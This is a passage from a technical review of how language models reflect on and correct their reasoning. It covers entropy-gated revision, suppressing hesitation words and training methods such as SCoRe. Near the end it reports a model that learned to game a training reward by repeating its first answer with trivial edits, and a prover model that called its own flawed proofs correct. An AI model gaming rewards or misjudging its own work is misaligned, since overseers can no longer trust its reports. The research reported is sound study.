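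The single-pass comparison is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors. The 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which overlaps the intervals for both other models. The difference was much clearer over three rounds, in which GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 20%. Even so, the comparison covers three older models on primary-school mathematics, and the classification relies on models that often failed to recognise their own mistakes. Some of DeepSeek's errors could also be due to faulty reference answers, which revision would not fix.

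Part of the pattern would arise even if stronger models made the same kinds of errors as weaker ones. A model that solves 94% of the problems has already solved the easier ones, so its remaining errors are on harder problems. Highly capable models can still gain from revision. In Liu and Meng's experiments, repeated revision raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 0.6 points and o3-mini's by 3.4, but lowered GPT-5's.

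Revision improves a stronger model's accuracy only if it very rarely changes right answers to wrong ones. At DeepSeek's initial accuracy and single-pass correction rate, revision would lower accuracy if it did this to more than about 1.1% of the right answers. Li did not measure how often this happens, because the experiment revised only wrong answers.

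## What reflection does inside a chain of thought

Researchers can compare accuracy before and after a self-critique pass because the pass starts from a finished answer. Reflection within a chain of thought lacks that starting point, so they first have to decide where in the trace it occurs.

Some papers identify reflection by its wording. *FoE* (2026) uses a language model to mark every stretch of text in which the reasoning model openly verifies or doubts its work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and counts a step as reflection only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, as in "I may have made a mistake".

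*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead used answers to identify reflection. A language model read each trace and extracted as candidate answers all lines that stated an answer to the problem or were within one trivial step of it. Everything in the trace after the first candidate counts as reflection. Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and judged about 94% of them correctly extracted. They saw only the extracted lines, so the check could not detect missed candidates.

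### Confirmation and correction

Kang and colleagues applied this method to eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces per model. They call a reflection confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective.

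They report that reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The table uses their more detailed results, which give a somewhat lower token range. "Errors removed" is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed | Tokens spent on reflection |
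|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was. Most first answers were right, so most reflections had nothing to correct. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 first answers right and reflects four times in each trace. If it fixes 4 of its 20 wrong answers, only 1% of its 400 reflections are corrective, but they remove a fifth of its errors.

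However, some apparent corrections may be extraction errors. Reflection added 3.4 to 8.6 points on OlympiadBench and 2.6 to 5.6 on MATH500, but never more than 2.9 on the AIME and AMC problems. Unlike AIME, OlympiadBench and MATH500 have some answers that are fractions or formulas, which an extractor can more easily record in the wrong form. If the extractor garbles a correct first answer but records a later one properly, the model seems to have corrected a mistake it never made. About 6% of the checked candidates were in the wrong form, more than any model's average gain.

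The models also reflected most on the benchmarks where their first answers were most often right. Magistral Small produced an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, where 94% of its first answers were right, but 4.0 on AIME 2025, where 70% were.

### Reflective training data improves first answers

Training on long, reflective traces makes models more accurate, even though reflection fixes few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took successful traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, ending after the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the original model write a final answer for each version. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each had 28 million tokens, so the set with the least reflection covered 6,754 problems and the set with the most covered 3,405.

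The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher for the most reflective set than for the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for 1.15 of 3.8 points, so its contribution depends on which model wrote the training data.

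Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces show the student several ways to solve the same problem. They did not test this directly, but they did test whether models learn to correct themselves from examples of correction. They collected about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that included a correction and one that had only confirmations, and varied the proportion of each type in the training data. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no consistent trend, and the models got no better at changing a wrong candidate answer to a right one.

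Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### The cost of stopping at an early answer

Kang and colleagues then tried cutting reflection short. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers while Qwen3-8B was writing and stopped the reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. They added a second small model that predicted from the problem alone whether reflection would help. When the prediction was yes, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate. The combined system saved 24.5% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, from 84.7% to 81.8%.

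That loss means almost a fifth more wrong answers. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5 points. A more cautious setting lost only 1 point on average but saved just 12% of tokens.

On AIME 2024, stopping at the first detected answer lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points, although the earlier analysis found that reflection added only 0.4 points on that benchmark. The detector may have mistaken intermediate results for answers, but with only 30 problems, the difference could also be partly chance.

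### Checks before the first answer

Counting only the text after a candidate answer as reflection leaves out all earlier checking. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote 77% of its tokens before its first candidate answer. If a model catches an algebra error in that portion, the correction improves its first answer but isn't counted as reflection.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 traces step by step and found far more of these local checks (19.1 per trace) than checks of a complete solution (6.1). When a model explicitly contradicted one of its earlier steps, the replacement was correct 84% of the time and the original 64%. Replacements also fed into a correct final answer more often (20% of cases, compared with 5%). Some of that second difference is expected, because a model that has just rejected a step is unlikely to build on it. The researchers also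 relied on language models to label and judge the steps. On the hand-labelled traces, the best model's labels for the links between steps scored only 0.646 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

These traces included science questions and debates as well as mathematics. On the mathematics and science problems, steps that reasoning models later approved were correct 78.1% of the time, steps they were unsure about 66.2%, and steps they criticised 45.6%. Steps that models doubted were therefore more likely to be wrong, but nearly half of the steps they criticised were correct.

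Complete changes of approach are rarer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found them in about 6.3% of more than a million traces. When Qwen2.5-1.5B changed approach on a mathematics problem, it was right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% when it did not. This comparison exaggerates any harm, because models tend to change approach when they are stuck. Comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap from about 18 points to about 8. On cryptic crosswords, traces with a change were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the same adjustment left a difference small enough to be due to chance.

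Prompted checks also have mixed effects outside mathematics. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes adding "Wait, let me verify each step..." after a model's reasoning and letting it continue. On 40 logical deduction problems, this raised Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy from 27.5% to 77.5%. On 40 problems from PrOntoQA, another logic test, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87.5% to 65.0%.

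### When searching within a trace pays off

In theory, reflection could do much more than these averages suggest. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) compares a model that learns from failed attempts within one trace with a model that starts afresh each time. If a solution takes n steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 80% per step, the model that starts afresh needs an average of about 87 attempts to solve a 20-step problem and about 7,500 to solve a 40-step problem.

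Reflection can reduce the number of paths left to try by finding where an attempt went wrong. A problem with 20 steps and two options at each has about a million possible paths. Learning only that one attempt failed rules out one path, but learning that its first step was wrong rules out half of them.

In the theory, each time the model rejects a step, that step becomes less likely relative to the alternatives by a factor of e^η. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed then grows roughly in line with

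(n × W / (r × η)) × log(1/γ)

W is the maximum number of options at each step, r is the probability that reflection finds the first mistake, and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to continuing correctly from a correct step. The full bound has two more terms, but neither grows faster with n. Doubling the length of the problem now roughly doubles the number of attempts instead of squaring it.

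The advantage of reflection depends on finding mistakes early. If reflection only rejects steps in the second half of a 40-step attempt, the probability of choosing the right first step can stay the same for about a million attempts. In this theory, confirming a wrong step lowers the chance of success because it makes that step more likely.

The proof also assumes that the model never resumes from a path it has rejected. Real models often do. Wolf and colleagues examined failed AIME 2025 traces from three distilled models and measured how many kept returning to rejected paths:

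| Model | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44% | 28% |

The theory therefore describes what reflection could achieve in a model that avoids these loops. To test actual models, the researchers cut successful traces at each "Wait" and sampled 100 answers from each cut. The chance of a right answer usually changed little from one cut to the next and sometimes fell, but occasionally it rose sharply. Averaging over all reflections therefore understates the value of the few that help a lot.

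The assumption that models can locate their mistakes is more plausible for reasoning models than for the older models that Tyen and colleagues tested. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, QwQ-32B located 90.3% of errors in multi-step arithmetic, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4. The gap was smaller on word sorting, at 53.2% against 35.0%. However, the benchmark supplies the faulty reasoning, and a model may find it harder to spot its own mistakes.

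### Voicing uncertainty

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that expressing doubt is useful even when the model cannot point to a mistake, because a false assumption can lead to pages of consistent algebra with no contradiction to alert it. They call a correction reactive if a visible error prompts it and proactive if the model doubts its work without seeing one. Standard models corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of solutions, nearly always reactively. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of corrections were proactive.

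According to Kim and colleagues, a model may have internal signs that its reasoning is unreliable, but it can act on them only once it has put them into words, as in "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right". They prove that regular expressions of doubt are enough to make the model certain of an answer. Suppose its uncertainty about the answer starts at H₀ bits, it voices doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, and each expression of doubt removes at least δ bits. The expected number of steps to reach a lower level, h, is then at most

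(H₀ − h) / (ρ × δ)

If a model starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, expresses doubt at one step in 20, and each doubt removes 0.1 bits, it reaches 0.5 bits after an average of 500 steps.

The proof assumes that each expression of doubt makes the model less uncertain, which is the most disputed point. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) argues that such language helps models avoid repetition, but *Circular Reasoning* found that words such as "wait" were most frequent just before a loop. The proof also concerns only certainty, so it applies equally to a model that becomes sure of a wrong answer. In an example from Kim and colleagues, token entropy fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions.

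Their experiments are better evidence. They took failed solutions from two base models, cut them at points between 20% and 90% of the way through, and let the models continue. Inserting a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to a right answer for about 15% of the failed solutions. Without it, recovery fell to almost zero for the latest cuts. The phrase contains no hint about the mistake, so the models must have found the correction themselves. But every solution was already wrong, so the experiment could measure only recovery, not whether the phrase can do harm.

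Models often express doubt about correct work. On average, only 24.4% of the reasoning models' spontaneous doubts came when they were on a wrong path. To tell whether these doubts indicated errors better than chance, one would also need to know how often the models were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt.

Kim and colleagues also trained models to stop voicing doubt by fine-tuning each one on 800 of its own correct solutions that expressed none. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 24 before this training and 13 after, while the 7B version fell from 15 to 9. The researchers compared these models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on 800 ordinary solutions, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the decline.

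### Tests that alter individual steps

A more direct way to test whether a step matters is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly alter the numbers in one step, ask the model for its answer straight away, and measure how much the probability of its original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The average size of the two changes is the step's True-Thinking Score.

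The second measurement is especially important for checks. Suppose altering a check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier work is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when it is not. The first case alone would make the check seem useless, but the answer depends heavily on it in the second. Averaging the two drops gives the check a score of (0.01 + 0.40) / 2, or about 0.21.

The researchers call steps with almost no effect "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron 3 Super's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, although some were self-checks. The results suggest that much of the text in long traces is dispensable, but not that reflection is especially so.

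Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron 3 Super's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. It still scored 88% on MATH, and its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

Some decorative checks contain information that the model could have used. The researchers looked at cases where altering earlier steps led the model to a wrong answer even though a later check was correct. They calculated the average difference in internal activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations for the check. At best, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

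The True-Thinking Score probably underestimates the value of expressing doubt. A question such as "Wait, is that correct?" helps by changing what the model writes next, but the test makes the model answer before it can write anything else. Von Recum and colleagues avoided this problem by letting models continue after each change to a trace. They made seven kinds of change at five points in each trace, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their models could solve.

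The models usually reached the right answer even after the researchers inserted a false statement or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. They often responded by expressing doubt, which helped them recover, but irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the trace. Paraphrasing was meant to preserve the content, but it removed many expressions of doubt, and the traces became shorter and less accurate. This is further evidence that expressing doubt helps, but the unfamiliar style of the paraphrase may also have lowered accuracy. The paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step.

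## Using entropy to switch reflection on or off

Expressing doubt can rescue a wrong solution, but models often express it when their work is already right. If entropy could separate the two cases, a developer could prompt reflection where it is likely to help and block it elsewhere. Methods that attempt this follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Let the model write until a checkpoint, which may be the next token, a blank line or the end of an answer.
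2. Measure its uncertainty there, from the next-token distribution or from a trial answer.
3. If uncertainty is above an upper threshold, make the model reconsider.
4. If uncertainty is below a lower threshold, make the model commit, by blocking the words that open new checks or by asking for the answer.
5. Otherwise, let the model carry on.
6. Repeat until the model answers or reaches a limit on tokens or revisions.

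Most methods use only one of the two thresholds. Triggering methods, like the learned revision gates described earlier, act at step 3, and suppression methods, like early exit, act at step 4. Other methods change the training rewards so that the model hesitates less without any monitor.

### Entrospect and the choice of revision

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Entrospect*, redesigned Self-Refine for models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. Such models often produce poor feedback on their own answers, and Self-Refine passes all of it to the revision step. Entrospect has the model list its suggestions separately and applies only one. For each suggestion it calculates

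H(revised answer without the suggestion) − H(revised answer with the suggestion)

and picks the suggestion with the largest difference. Suppose the revised answer has an entropy of 0.60 bits without any suggestion, 0.45 after "check the sign in line 3" and 0.30 after "ignore the negative root". Entrospect picks the advice about the root, even if the negative root is the right answer.

Entrospect uses entropy to choose which revision to make, but not to decide whether to revise. It always revises at least once, and it stops when two successive answers have a similarity of at least 0.9, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. The published pseudocode mistakenly never updates the largest entropy drop found so far, so following it literally would apply the last suggestion that lowers entropy instead of the one that lowers it most.

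The table gives accuracy on 600 MATH problems, 120 from each of five difficulty levels.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | Entrospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 94.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 83.8% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 55.0% | 65.8% | 56.8% | 69.7% |

Entrospect's largest lead over Self-Refine was 36.2 points, with Llama, partly because Self-Refine scored 17.4 points below a direct answer. Entrospect's lead over a plain chain of thought was 2 to 7 points. It also ran up to 2.8 times as fast as Self-Refine on MATH and up to 10 times as fast on a test of spotting false answers. When Yan and colleagues replaced the similarity rule with five fixed rounds, accuracy on MATH fell by 1.8 to 8.9 points, so the later rounds spoiled more answers than they corrected.

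Some of the scores are hard to believe. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same 1.5B model scored 83.5% on MATH500 without revision, far below the 94.2% here. Yan and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing right answers by right plus wrong ones, which would inflate it if they left out responses that never reached an answer. On 100 GPQA questions, Entrospect beat both other methods with every model but got only 14 to 24 right, while guessing among the usual four options would get about 25.

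### Asking for a second look

*Entropy-Guided Loop* (2025) describes a method that allows one revision, and only if at least one measure of uncertainty exceeds its threshold. The model then receives a short report listing its uncertain tokens, the most likely alternatives to each and the surrounding text, so it can correct those places without rewriting the whole answer.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether uncertainty shows when a second look is worthwhile. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem, then asked again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 paired attempts. They present this gain as a result of triggering reconsideration under high entropy, but it comes from applying the cue to every attempt. They separately compared the fifth of attempts with the highest entropy with the rest, and found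 larger gains in the uncertain group.

In their counts, the second pass fixed 23.3% of the wrong answers (50,574) and broke 22.8% of the right ones (23,500). At those rates, revision raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 51%. On cryptic crosswords, the second pass broke 62% of the right answers, but accuracy still rose by 0.45 points because so few were right to begin with. Some of these changes would have happened without the cue, because most of the attempts used random sampling.

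The model's spontaneous changes of approach were not reliable even when entropy was high. Among the most uncertain maths attempts, those with such a change were correct 7.4 percentage points less often than those without one. After adjusting for which problem was attempted, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Acting on single uncertain tokens

A method can also intervene at an uncertain token, before a mistake spreads. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) interrupts the model when token entropy passes a threshold and starts a slower search. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) reruns the model's upper layers at roughly the 5% most uncertain tokens. Neither method needs correct answers to decide where to intervene. However, high token entropy does not always indicate a difficult decision. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) points out that it can occur at words such as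 "the", where the model is choosing between phrasings. Its method therefore also checks how much attention a token receives before exploring alternatives.

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of this approach. Its method, HEST, trains a small probe to map the model's internal activations into a curved space in which confident states lie towards one learned point. When token entropy exceeds a threshold (1.44 bits in the main model), HEST shifts the activations slightly towards that point and has the model choose the token again. HEST thus minimises entropy at only a few tokens, typically 0.8% to 3.0% of those in a solution.

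On 5,000 MATH problems, HEST raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 75.8% to 76.8%. It fixed 134 wrong answers and broke 86 right ones, a harm rate of 2.3%. On MATH500, applying a shift at uncertain tokens raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while shifts of about the same size lowered it by 0.2 points when applied at every token and by 0.4 points when applied at paragraph breaks. If a response with HEST reaches its length limit, the researchers use the ordinary response instead, so the accuracy figures don't reflect any runaway reasoning that the shifts cause.

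### Blocking "Wait" when the answer looks settled

Suppression methods start from the opposite end and try to identify reflections that the model can do without. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, judge this by the model's confidence in a trial answer. At each blank line, their system requests such an answer and calculates

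C = 1 − (average token entropy of the trial answer / log V)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It then blocks "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" with probability

max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1)

The system blocks these words 80% of the time when certainty is 0.98, and never when it is 0.9 or below. The reasoning otherwise continues as usual.

The 0.9 threshold is less strict than it sounds because log V is large. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, C reaches 0.9 once average entropy falls to about 1.7 bits, equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. The gradual increase in blocking partly offsets this.

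The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with suppression | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.7% | 64.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 80.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.9% | 29.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.2% | 80.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 72.5% | 38.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8% | 65.2% | 41.9% |

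The two models that saved the most tokens lost accuracy. The loss was larger than average for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, where accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.6%, or about 18 more wrong answers out of 500.

Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the system blocks the same words without regard to certainty. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 40 AMC problems, with three attempts at each:

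| Share of hesitation words blocked | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| All | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Depends on certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

Removing all the hesitation words reduced the model's correct answers from 105 to 92, so some of these words are useful. The certainty rule saved about as many tokens as blocking half of the words but kept accuracy 8 points higher. This is good evidence that entropy helps to choose which reflections to block, although it comes from one model and a small set of problems.

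### Removing reflections that only affirm

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, look at the probability of the hesitation word rather than confidence in the answer. They define a self-affirmation reflection as one that only confirms what came before, often ending in a phrase such as "that's correct". To find these reflections, they had a larger model label each step in solutions to 500 problems. Its labels matched their own 80.6% of the time on the 20 problems they checked.

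Self-affirmation reflections tended to open with a less probable word than other reflections did. When the researchers resampled from the points where self-affirmation reflections began, the model sometimes continued the solution instead of checking it. It reflected more consistently at the points where other reflections began. Their method therefore sets the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it is below a threshold. This requires no trial answers and adds almost no computation.

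However, the two kinds of reflection overlap. Liu and colleagues conclude that thresholds up to 0.3 remove self-affirmation with little effect on other reflections, but their largest savings come from thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9. The table compares the lower and higher thresholds, using averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at 0.3 | Saved at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.7 or 0.9 | Saved at 0.7 or 0.9 |
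|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.9% | 65.2% | 6.5% | 64.2% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 81.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 82.0% | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88.2% | 89.0% | 0.6% | 88.2% | 11.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 92.2% | 2.6% | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.5% | 92.3% | 2.7% | 91.9% | 8.4% |

Most of the savings therefore come from blocking "wait" even where the model gives it a high probability, and those cases must include many reflections of other kinds. Accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the model can still start a correction with another word.

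The threshold also becomes less useful once a loop has started. In one example, a model repeatedly confirmed an answer, and each repetition made the opening word more probable. A rule that blocks only improbable words stops working when that word's probability rises above the threshold, so the rule has to act early.

Liu and colleagues also used the rule in training. They started from an existing method that rewards correct answers less the longer they are, and blocked low-probability "wait" tokens in a quarter of the sampled responses. With a mild length penalty, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote 49.9% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.7%. The existing method alone cut tokens by 40.5% and raised accuracy to 66.6%, so blocking "wait" shortened responses further but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

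### Rewarding certainty only when the answer is right

Cumulative entropy regulation trains a model to finish its reasoning with low average uncertainty. Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, track the running average of token entropy,

(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_t) / t

In ordinary models, this average rose at first and then levelled off or fell. In Qwen3-8B with thinking on, it kept rising, even though the right answer to an example problem appeared about a third of the way through.

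The method uses GRPO with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and

1 + e^(−E) / 2

for a right one, where E is the running average at the end, measured with natural logarithms. A right answer with E at 0.2 earns 1.41, and one with E at 0.5 earns 1.30. This gap seems small, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight attempts are right, four at each level, the more certain ones score +1 and the others −1. Correctness then has no influence on the update, and training discourages the less certain solutions even though they are right.

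Bin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on the GSM8K training problems, with these results:

| Benchmark | 4B accuracy, before and after | 4B tokens saved | 8B accuracy, before and after | 8B tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8%, 94.1% | 71% | 94.6%, 92.6% | 55% |
| MATH500 | 65.2%, 64.8% | 39% | 65.8%, 65.8% | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 64.4%, 61.1% | 19% | 63.3%, 65.6% | 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9%, 51.1% | 21% | 46.7%, 53.3% | 22% |

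The models shortened their responses most on easy problems, where needless checking is most common. But the entropy reward accounts for only part of the reduction. Training the 4B model on correctness alone cut its GSM8K responses from 1,349 tokens to 887 and raised accuracy to 95.2%. Adding the entropy reward reduced the length to 391 tokens and accuracy to 94.1%. The MATH500 scores are also suspiciously low, since Huang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B at 92.7% on the same benchmark. Strict answer matching may have marked many right answers wrong.

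The reward uses average entropy, which a model can lower by repeating itself confidently, as happened in some runs described earlier. Responses got shorter here, so there is no sign of that problem, but the reward formula still allows it.

### Penalising late hesitation

Jiang and colleagues' adaptive entropy-sparing penalises particular tokens instead of whole responses. In each group of attempts, the shortest correct response sets a reference length, T. The method then looks at longer correct responses and lowers the training signal for the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy, but only for those that come after position T. For a token at position t, the deduction is

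2 × η × log(t / T)

where η runs from 0 for the shortest of these longer responses to 1 for the longest. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, so each right one scores +0.58, and the shortest takes 1,000 tokens. If the longest has a high-entropy "Wait" at position 2,000, the deduction is 1.39 and that token's signal becomes −0.81. Training makes the word less likely at that point, while an equally uncertain "Wait" at position 500 keeps its positive signal.

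The design follows from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues cut traces at high-entropy tokens. Removing everything after the last such token saved 26.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing the last four segments saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, which means many of the earlier transitions were useful.

After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote 52.9% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. The 7B version wrote 46.7% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.2%, although it fell by a point on MATH500. Token use fell by similar amounts on four harder benchmarks, which included law-school admission questions and GPQA. None of the comparison models was trained on the same problems without a length-related control, so the accuracy gains may come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

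A comparison with random penalties better isolates the value of entropy. When the researchers penalised the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the 7B model's MATH500 responses were even shorter than with entropy-based penalties (1,734 tokens versus 2,103), but accuracy was lower (88.5% versus 91.7%). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address low-entropy loops, which were rare in their training runs.

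*Taming the Thinker* (2026) also allows for useful hesitation. It penalises high-entropy tokens in right answers, mainly on easy problems, and rewards them in wrong answers, mainly on hard ones. If 75% of the attempts at a problem are right, the share of tokens it penalises in a right answer is three times the share it rewards in a wrong one. If only 25% are right, the share it rewards is three times the share it penalises.

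### Lost answers and confident mistakes

Only d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, and Zhang and colleagues, report how many right answers their interventions turned wrong, and neither team was trying to save tokens. The suppression and training studies report only net accuracy, so even where accuracy held steady, some of the lost reflections may have been needed.

These controls all fail when a model is confident in a wrong answer. A trigger based on high entropy never fires, and a suppression rule makes correction less likely by blocking words that might begin one. The trial answers described earlier showed that such errors are not rare. In the HEST experiment, 73% of the MATH problems had ten or fewer uncertain tokens in their ordinary solutions, and about 10% of those solutions, roughly 375, were wrong. These wrong solutions made up three in ten of the model's errors.

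Yan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Entrospect, whose choice of revision becomes unreliable when the model is overconfident. Bin and colleagues note that their training can lead a model to settle on a wrong answer. During training, they use an answer key to reward certainty only in correct responses, but the model has no key when it faces a new problem and may commit just as early to a mistake.

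## Training for self-correction and checking against outside evidence

When a model is confident in a wrong answer, its entropy is low, so measuring entropy won't reveal the mistake. Developers can train the model to check its work better, or test the work against something other than the model's own judgement, such as the output of a program.

### Why asking is not enough

A prompt such as "check your answer" changes the model's input but not its parameters. Ordinary training does little to train a model to look for its own errors, because neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning on final answers directly rewards recognising that a finished answer is wrong.

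*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a model that writes mathematical proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof once it had the verifier's criticism, so its main weakness was judging its own work.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. After its first attempt, the model received a prompt suggesting that there might be an error, with an instruction to correct it if so. The model corrected 23 of its 237 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 10%, but changed 79 of its 263 right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of 30%. Its score fell from 263 to 207.

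### SCoRe and the problem of trivial edits

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of corrections. Kumar and colleagues trained on real cases of the model correcting itself and on artificial pairs of a wrong answer followed by a right one. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stays right. The table compares these approaches with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they then developed.

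| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 207 | 23 | 79 |
| Real corrections | 277 | 206 | 27 | 98 |
| Real corrections, plus right answers kept | 268 | 270 | 13 | 11 |
| Artificial pairs | 262 | 271 | 27 | 18 |
| Artificial pairs, plus right answers kept | 275 | 275 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 300 | 322 | 29 | 7 |

A model trained only on real corrections always sees a wrong first answer, so it gets no practice at leaving a right one unchanged. Adding that practice to the artificial pairs overcorrected the problem, and revision no longer fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Fine-tuning on artificial pairs also made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the new ones it produced as training went on.

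Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own current answers. Kumar and colleagues first had the model make two attempts at each problem and rewarded the second. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it with trivial edits or none. This strategy gets as much reward on the training problems as real correction.

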